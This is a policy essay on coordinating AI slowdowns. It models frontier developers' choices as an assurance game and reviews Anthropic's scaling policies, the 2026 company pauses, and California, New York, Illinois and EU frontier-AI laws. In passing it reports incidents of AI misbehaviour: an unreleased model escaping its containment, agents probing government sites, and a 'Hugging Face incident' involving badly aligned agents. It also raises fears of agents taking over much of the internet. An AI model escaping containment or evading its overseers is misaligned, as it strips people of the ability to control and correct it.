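The theorem of second best gives reason to doubt only some compromises. Wiens complains that political theorists often treat any obstacle to an ideal as enough to trigger the theorem, when only certain kinds do. Lipsey himself has no objection to taxing heavy polluters before anyone has worked out how the tax interacts with every other fault in the economy. Many partial measures on AI are also safe to adopt alone. Better computer security makes a hospital safer, and pandemic defences protect the public, whatever foreign developers do. Employees who can report dangerous practices without losing their jobs make their company easier to oversee, even if its rivals' employees lack the same protection.

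To tell the two kinds of measure apart, we can assume that governments never adopt anything else from the ideal policy, and ask whether the measure worsens the harm that the missing parts were meant to prevent. A pause by one developer fails this test because the missing part is restraint by its rivals, and the pause gives them the lead. A measure that leaves the harm unchanged passes, though it may still be useless or too expensive.

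This is an informal version of Schwarz's condition. He finds it plausible that when a state's valuable features contribute separately, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal. Laws are rarely valuable in themselves, so we can't assume that they add up in this way, and we have to check each one.

Plan A contains measures of both kinds. Its requirement to publish nearly all AI research is meant to operate under a common ceiling on capabilities. Without that ceiling, publication would speed up every developer, including the reckless ones, so a government that adopted only this requirement might well increase the danger. A register of large chip purchases, by contrast, would not help anyone build superintelligence faster. Critics such as Naam fear that tracking chips will lead to state control, but they would object at least as strongly to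 Plan A as a whole, so their objection is not specific to partial adoption.

Some measures pause development briefly. If one country requires a safety test that takes two weeks, its developers lose two weeks to foreign rivals. That loss is small compared with a lead of several months, and the test may catch a dangerous model whatever the rivals do. A two-year testing requirement in the same country would be much closer to the unilateral pause in the example, and its supporters would need a good reason to expect other countries to copy it.

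## What one company or government can do before others act

Frontier developers often say they want AI to advance more slowly but can't slow down alone. This may be an excuse, or it may be sincere. A simple game theory model shows what a sincere actor in that position needs from the others and what it can offer them.

### The assurance game

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The first number in each cell is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B. All the values are illustrative.

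| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both do best if both slow. A prefers to slow if it is sure that B will slow, because 4 is more than 3, and to race if it is sure that B will race, because 2 is more than 0. Two developers who both want a slowdown can therefore rationally keep racing indefinitely. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player would slow if assured that the other would too. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* to A and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A should slow only if *q* is more than two-thirds. The threshold for a partial pause was different because one developer moved first and the others could follow.

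If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma: racing is the better choice whatever the other developer does, and assurance no longer helps. Which game developers are in depends on what they think the winner gets. A chief executive who expects the winner to lose control of its own AI will put little value on racing alone, while one who expects lasting dominance at small risk will value it highly.

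A can improve its position with a conditional commitment, a promise to slow if B does. If B believes the promise, B can no longer expect to race while A slows. Slowing then gets B 4 and racing gets it 2, so B slows. A risks very little, because it keeps racing until B acts. But if both developers promise only to follow, both can keep their promises while racing forever. A treaty avoids this by taking effect for everyone on a fixed date once the named parties have signed.

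The promise also has to be credible. In the assurance game, A has no reason to break it, because A prefers to slow down if B has. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, A would gain by announcing a slowdown and racing in secret. Suppose there is a probability *d* that inspectors catch a secret racer in time for the other side to resume racing. The expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 5 − 3*d*, which is less than the payoff of 4 from keeping the promise if *d* is above one-third. With these numbers, even fairly unreliable inspection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a larger gain from cheating would require better inspection.

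Who decides whether the condition has been met also matters. If A promises to slow once B is "safe enough", and only A judges B's safety, A can always say that B falls short.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the promise but gave the company more discretion in applying it. Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from dangerous capabilities, and lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

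Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped the promise. The old policy had committed the company to bringing its own models' risk down to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. Anthropic argued that what matters to society is the total risk from everyone's models. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new version. In 2023 he had expressed much the same fear about a pause that only conscientious developers would observe.

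Version 3.0 puts Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry in separate columns of a table, with a row for each dangerous capability. The two columns differ most in the row for AI that can automate research. Anthropic's working threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, in one year. At that point the company plans to attempt ambitious security research, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish the findings with outside review.

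Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding than its plans for itself. It says every frontier developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse it, and that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic's own plan consists mostly of actions to take rather than results to demonstrate, so a developer could complete it and still be unable to make this argument. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for some less advanced capabilities, but it declines to guarantee that it can meet this one alone.

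The row may soon apply. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. This is close to the threshold if the two measures are comparable, which they may not be.

An appendix contains the conditional commitments. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

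- It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

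Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The second commitment is the kind of promise that helps in an assurance game. But neither commitment covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. One reckless developer near the frontier is enough to release Anthropic from both, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence that there is one.

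A good defence of the change is that a company that would abandon a demanding pledge under pressure does better not to make it, just as Professor Procrastinate does better to decline the review. Version 3.0 also makes Anthropic's reasoning easier to inspect. If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other models are dangerous too, it must publish its analysis of the competition, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report.

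However, Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen when it gave up its pledge to stop for safety even if rivals did not. That pledge had removed one of the rivals' reasons for racing. They can now expect that Anthropic will probably keep going if they do. This may be a more accurate forecast of what the company would have done anyway, but it gives a rival that wants to slow down less assurance than before.

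### Offers to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic extended the same reasoning to a general pause. Its *When AI builds itself* concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design and build their own successors without human help. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop under the same conditions. Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, and wanted a credible way for participants to show that they had slowed.

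Anthropic's call drew two kinds of criticism. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, did not believe the call was genuine and thought that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. The software blog Tech Trenches, which returned to the subject in *Same Song, New Ticker*, argued that Anthropic would never have to keep its promise because at least one rival would always refuse. The second criticism holds even if Anthropic is sincere. A conditional promise is less likely to take effect the more parties it depends on. If five developers each had an 80% chance of joining, independently of the others, all five would join only about a third of the time.

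On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that begins unconditionally. He linked the title phrase to the *Pacing the Frontier* letter and used it to mean building AI slowly enough to leave time to make it safe, without halting training. He had changed his mind over the summer because AI was helping to build its successors much faster than before, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

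He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because nobody would have known how to use the time. He wrote that studying the alignment of that year's weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are much more informative, so he now thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, and report incidents.
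2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise to slow down, so it helps make a conditional commitment workable. Similarly, banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks.

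Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that independent evaluators with such access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). He attached no condition. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

Altman's quick reply fits what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a good practice and competition leads others to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually then become more interested in the practice. An unconditional step can thus change a rival's incentives without an agreement. But this should work better for admitting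 evaluators, which takes a company little time, than for slowing down, which may lose it the lead. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

Even the evaluators have had less access than promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomed what both companies had done but judged that neither gave outsiders the full access an employee has, partly because both have intellectual property to hide.

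### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps during the year that slowed their own work. On 18 August, after an unreleased model had escaped the closed environment meant to contain it, OpenAI announced that it had paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. The company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

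In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that month, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. In a later essay, summarised by The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

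On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. The Straits Times reports that the delay freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security problems, and that Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

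Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Condition on rivals | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training | None | Two weeks of that training |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises to admit evaluators | None | Little or no delay |
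| 12 September | OpenAI promises the same | None stated, but it followed Anthropic | Little or no delay |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | None | "Real competitive cost", by its own account |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic delays pretraining | None | At least six weeks on the next model |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | None | Later releases |
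| Announced 30 November | Anthropic adopts a 14-day wait | None | Up to two weeks of faster research per model |

No one waited for a rival to act before taking these steps. OpenAI paused after failures of its own, which shows that a developer will stop to repair something. That is easier to justify to investors than stopping as a precaution. Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence that a company can slow down before anything goes wrong. The delay also seems to go beyond what the Responsible Scaling Policy required, since Anthropic had neither a clear lead nor, as far as anyone has shown, strong evidence that all its competitors were safe.

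It is hard to establish how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei wrote that "a six-week delay is very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If a lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. But Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The blog accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had disclosed one of more than a month in its stock-market filing of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing is weaker evidence than an inspection but stronger than an essay, and it gives rivals a reason to believe that Anthropic did wait.

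Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and updated its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the company abandoned its proposal, because Amodei had never asked for an end to training. Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos from February to June, and probably lost a good part of a several-month lead by doing so, according to Amodei's account, which Tech Trenches cites. OpenAI paused in September, but by early December its GPT 6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model, according to thezvi in *AI #197*.

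#### How much time a short wait buys

The 14-day wait has attracted the most scorn. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop. He had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the November essay he raised that figure to 85.

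Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that it will take six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off to reach the most dangerous levels of capability. If each of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waits delays the next generation by its full length, six of them add 84 days, or about 12 weeks. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Six of those waits would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that he considers so valuable. Anthropic's voluntary step would provide about a sixth to a quarter of that delay. Both delays would be shorter if developers used the wait to prepare the next training run.

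Anthropic seems willing to accept a delay of roughly 14 days alone, and roughly 60 to 90 days if its competitors had to accept the same delay. We would expect this difference in an assurance game. Unfortunately, the company decides which research counts as improving capabilities and which counts as safety work, which is exempt. Embedded evaluators could check these decisions if they had enough access.

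#### Whether the companies really want a general pause

In an assurance game, both players prefer slowing together to racing together. Amodei seems to have this preference about pacing AI development, but it is unclear whether he has it about a pause. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he thinks it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons would disappear if every country stopped together. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Until he does, rivals and governments can't tell whether their agreement would persuade Anthropic to stop or only to slow down somewhat.

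In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It wants shared rules requiring developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It suggests basing the thresholds largely on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a typical probability of one in ten has a perplexity of about 10, and a better model has a lower figure. OpenAI has begun publishing its own figures despite their commercial sensitivity. Competitors learn something useful about its pace without having to give anything in return, though they have to trust the figures.

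Agreement on the thresholds will be harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find it difficult to get every frontier developer to accept one.

### Governments that go first

A national government can remove much of this difficulty because it can make all the developers in its territory slow down at once. If American law required a wait of 60 to 90 days, Anthropic would lose no ground to OpenAI by waiting. Alberto judges that these two companies dominate progress at the frontier. If so, an American law would cover most of the competition that now makes developers hurry, and the remaining question would be how China responded.

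Kokotajlo now thinks that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise his reasoning, Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. A developer that is behind can study the leader's published methods and train its models on the outputs of better ones, so it has less to copy when the leader slows down.

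The obvious objection is that a country that slows alone loses its lead. Suppose the lead is *L* months at the present pace, and that after the United States regulates, American developers move at a fraction *u* of that pace and Chinese developers at a fraction *s*. If *s* is greater than *u*, the lead lasts for

*L* / (*s* − *u*) months.

Taking Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months as the lead, and inventing the other figures, gives the following results:

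| American pace | Chinese pace | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Full | 6 months |
| Half | Full | 12 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 24 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely |

The argument that the United States would lose its lead assumes that China keeps its present pace, while Kokotajlo expects China to slow. Both could be right at different times. While Chinese developers are six months behind, they may well continue at nearly full speed because they still have six months of American work to copy. Their pace should fall as they run out of things to copy. The United States might then lose most of its lead without China pulling far ahead. thezvi makes a similar distinction in reply to Amodei, and especially doubts that China would push the frontier much further.

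This is reassuring to someone who mainly fears a Chinese breakthrough, but less so to someone who wants to keep a lead of several months for safety work. Kokotajlo's reason would also be weaker if AI automated research in China, because Chinese developers would then need American ideas less.

Amodei accepts part of the case for going first. According to thezvi, he argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists those ways as restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures to stop competitors training on the outputs of American models. In the formula, each would lower *s* and make it safer for the United States to slow down.

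These measures would also make it harder for China to accept an invitation. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Kokotajlo's approach depends on persuading the Chinese government that American restraint is real and worth matching. If Chinese leaders expect the export controls to stay whatever China does, they have much less reason to agree. An American president who wants a deal may therefore have to offer to relax some of the measures that made it safe for the United States to act first.

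Much of the benefit depends on that agreement, since by Lifland's estimates domestic regulation alone is only slightly safer than leaving the matter to the leading company. American regulation might still be worth having if China never matched it, but it would leave most of the danger that concerns Kokotajlo. In September 2026 even American regulation looked distant. Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. A president who believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, so evidence that China would slow down too would not be enough to change his mind.

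## What governments were asked for and what they adopted

American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers while Congress has argued about AI. California is the best place to compare what a legislature asked for with what became law, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote a demanding bill in 2024 and a milder one in 2025.

### California's vetoed bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also required annual outside audits of compliance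 from 2026.

The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their training runs and all copies of their models that they controlled. Each developer would have written the conditions for a shutdown into its own safety protocol, and the bill would not have given the state its own means of shutting models down.

Wiener had already made concessions by then. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed a version of the bill that would have created a state body to oversee the development of these models. Anthropic asked him to remove that body, and the final bill had only a nine-member board to approve changes to the definition of a covered model.

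OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, and several prominent California Democrats in Congress voiced concerns, as The Hill reported. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that it might give the public false confidence while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the bill had fallen six votes short of that in the Assembly.

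### What survived in SB 53

Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on a replacement and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Two further acts, SB 813 and AB 1405, followed in September 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) |
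|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | AI auditors |
| Safety duties | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments | None for developers |
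| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required | Voluntary, with rules for auditors |
| Liability | State can sue for damages, including punitive damages | State can sue for penalties only | An audit counts as evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide it |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Auditors can lose their registration |

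The most important change from SB 1047 to SB 53 was in safety duties. SB 1047 would have held developers to a standard that a court could apply, whatever they had promised. SB 53 requires a large developer to write its own framework and follow it (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). The developer may later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Developers that promise more therefore take on more legal risk, which gives them an unfortunate incentive to promise little. The legislature wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the act doesn't require due care.

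An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and send the results to the Attorney General, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final act only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators were involved in assessing each new model, so a developer that involved none can comply by reporting that.

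SB 53 also defines a reportable incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident in which a model acted without a user's request and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can count even if nobody is injured, but not if it happens in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and happened during a test, so OpenAI could reasonably have argued that SB 53 did not require a report. That argument would have been much harder to make under SB 1047.

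The penalties fell by far more than the table suggests. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing power for a training run, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, while SB 53 allows up to $1 million. But SB 1047 reserved those fines for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer just for failing to publish a document. Developers with revenue below $500 million must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but SB 53's fines don't apply to them.

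SB 53 improves on the earlier bill in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model will get around its overseers. If AI research is automated, the automation will happen inside the companies, perhaps months before any release, so these summaries could contain the information a government most needs. But the public cannot request them, and the act does not let the office that receives them order a company to stop.

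### Rules for auditors in California

Industry had a serious argument against compulsory audits. In a 2025 letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations described the AI auditing profession as "virtually non-existent". Auditors had no agreed procedures and faced no professional penalty for bad work. The committee inferred that lawmakers' main difficulty was the lack of rules about who could audit and by what standards, and two bills proposed such rules.

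An early version of SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, might have protected developers from liability when a certified model was involved in a lawsuit, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. By July 2026 the bill no longer included that protection. It would create a seven-member state commission to write two sets of standards, one for testing whether a system met California law and the other for testing whether it was substantially safer than the law required.

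The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a trade association, opposed the bill outright because Ohio and Connecticut were developing their own schemes and companies might face conflicting standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, and several safety groups supported it.

The legislature then removed the commission and the two sets of standards. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* says SB 813 created the commission, but the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not include one. By January 2028, an existing state agency must instead publish criteria for recognising expert auditors, after consulting working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. A new clause confirms that developers do not have to hire an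 auditor to build or release a model.

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from conducting audits needed to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises successive versions of the bill, which became weaker in two ways. The starting date moved from January 2027 to January 2029. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them only during the audit, so an auditor could start work for the company within days of signing a favourable report, provided that nobody had discussed the job before the audit ended.

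SB 813 gained support as it was weakened. The Senate passed it 31 to 7 in January and approved the final version 37 to 0 in August. The summer's incidents, and not only the amendments, may have changed some senators' minds. McNerney's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, presents the act as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks.

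### New York, Illinois and the return of audits

New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened after the legislature passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done. It set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it. She signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, removed the bar on release, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

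A governor in New York can thus get a weaker law without vetoing anything. Hochul could have rejected the whole bill, so legislators who wanted any law had good reason to accept her terms. Newsom's veto had a similar but slower effect, since Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing what the governor had refused the year before.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The act borrows most of its content from California and New York but, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out, adds an annual independent audit that neither state's law requires. An earlier bill by state representative Daniel Didech, *HB4705*, included audits of large frontier developers along with provisions on chatbots and child protection. SB 315 requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois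 Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois adopted the audits that California had dropped from SB 53. An auditor under California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have checked whether a developer met the bill's requirements, including reasonable care. An Illinois auditor will instead check whether the developer has substantially complied with the state's act, which mostly means whether it published a framework and followed it. A developer can therefore pass the audit by following a poor framework. The audit should still catch a company that ignores its own rules, and the report must list any material departures from them and assess the company's internal controls. State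 officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

Illinois's audits and framework requirement begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but hardly any exist yet for frontier AI. California's criteria for expert auditors are due by the same date, so the first Illinois auditors may have little time to learn from them.

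The Illinois audit will matter well beyond Illinois. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026, Capitol News Illinois), and a frontier developer is unlikely to leave the Illinois market to avoid an audit. Running different safety programmes in different states would also be wasteful. Davis Wright Tremaine therefore describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, which can benefit residents of the other 47 states without further legislation there.

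### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe have had to document them, publish a summary of their training data and maintain a policy for obeying copyright law. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

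For the first year, the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, examine a model, and require its developer to reduce the risks. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can also fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times the most that California could impose for one violation.

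The act's rules on high-risk uses cover, for example, AI that helps decide whom to hire or who gets a loan. Companies must manage the risks, use suitable data and arrange for human oversight. The main rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the main rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had argued for more time because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready. Businesses had also complained for years that the act would hold Europe back against American and Chinese competitors.

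The Omnibus delayed the act's rules on particular uses of AI but left its rules on developing the most capable models in force. Whether this weakened the important part of the act depends on which account of AI is right. Someone who fears superintelligence will be relieved that the rules on the most capable models survived. Narayanan and Kapoor have more reason to regret the delay, because they favour rules on particular uses.

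### Attempts to override the states

Congress could replace state AI laws with a single federal law, or override them without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1. The Trump administration and leading Republicans were still pressing for a pause on state AI laws in September, when Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025) appeared. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Illinois passed SB 315 five months later.

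California's drafters prepared for a federal law by writing SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. The law also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting incidents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed it as a path to "harmonization with the federal government". Although California fears preemption by Congress, SB 53 itself bars the state's cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.

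A federal law need not be weaker. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the California committee's summary, a licensed outside organisation would check large developers twice a year, assessing both whether a company's framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. That would close the largest gap in the Illinois audit. The draft is a basis for discussion, not a law, and a company could support it sincerely or use it as a reason to wait.

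### The White House Accord and the talks with China

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump promised to appoint someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead what he called a Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported that month.

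The White House accord thus provided for external auditors in the same year that California declined to require them. For a company that does business in Illinois, this promise adds little from 2028, though it could bring in an auditor earlier. It may also make audit requirements easier to pass elsewhere, because companies that have promised audits will find it harder to tell state legislators that audits are impossible.

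The United States and China announced vaguer plans. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the American government said on 25 September that the two countries would open a channel for AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two countries planned to hold the next exchange no later than November.

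Neither announcement limited what anyone may build. A channel for incidents could still be useful, because without one, a government might mistake an attack by runaway AI agents for an attack by the other government. The channel also lets officials who may one day have to negotiate a slowdown practice talking to each other. But the Chinese government didn't adopt the word "superintelligence" in the name, and Plan A depends on both governments coming to see superintelligence as a shared danger.

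### Why some provisions survived

Actual or threatened vetoes by the governors explain much of what was lost in California and New York, while the leading companies' support may explain much of what Illinois kept. Axios noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53. By the time Illinois voted, both OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, including its audits. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) records that the state's House passed the bill unanimously. Three cases can't prove that company support made the difference, and Illinois legislators may have wanted audits anyway. But no American state has yet imposed a major duty on frontier developers that all of them opposed.

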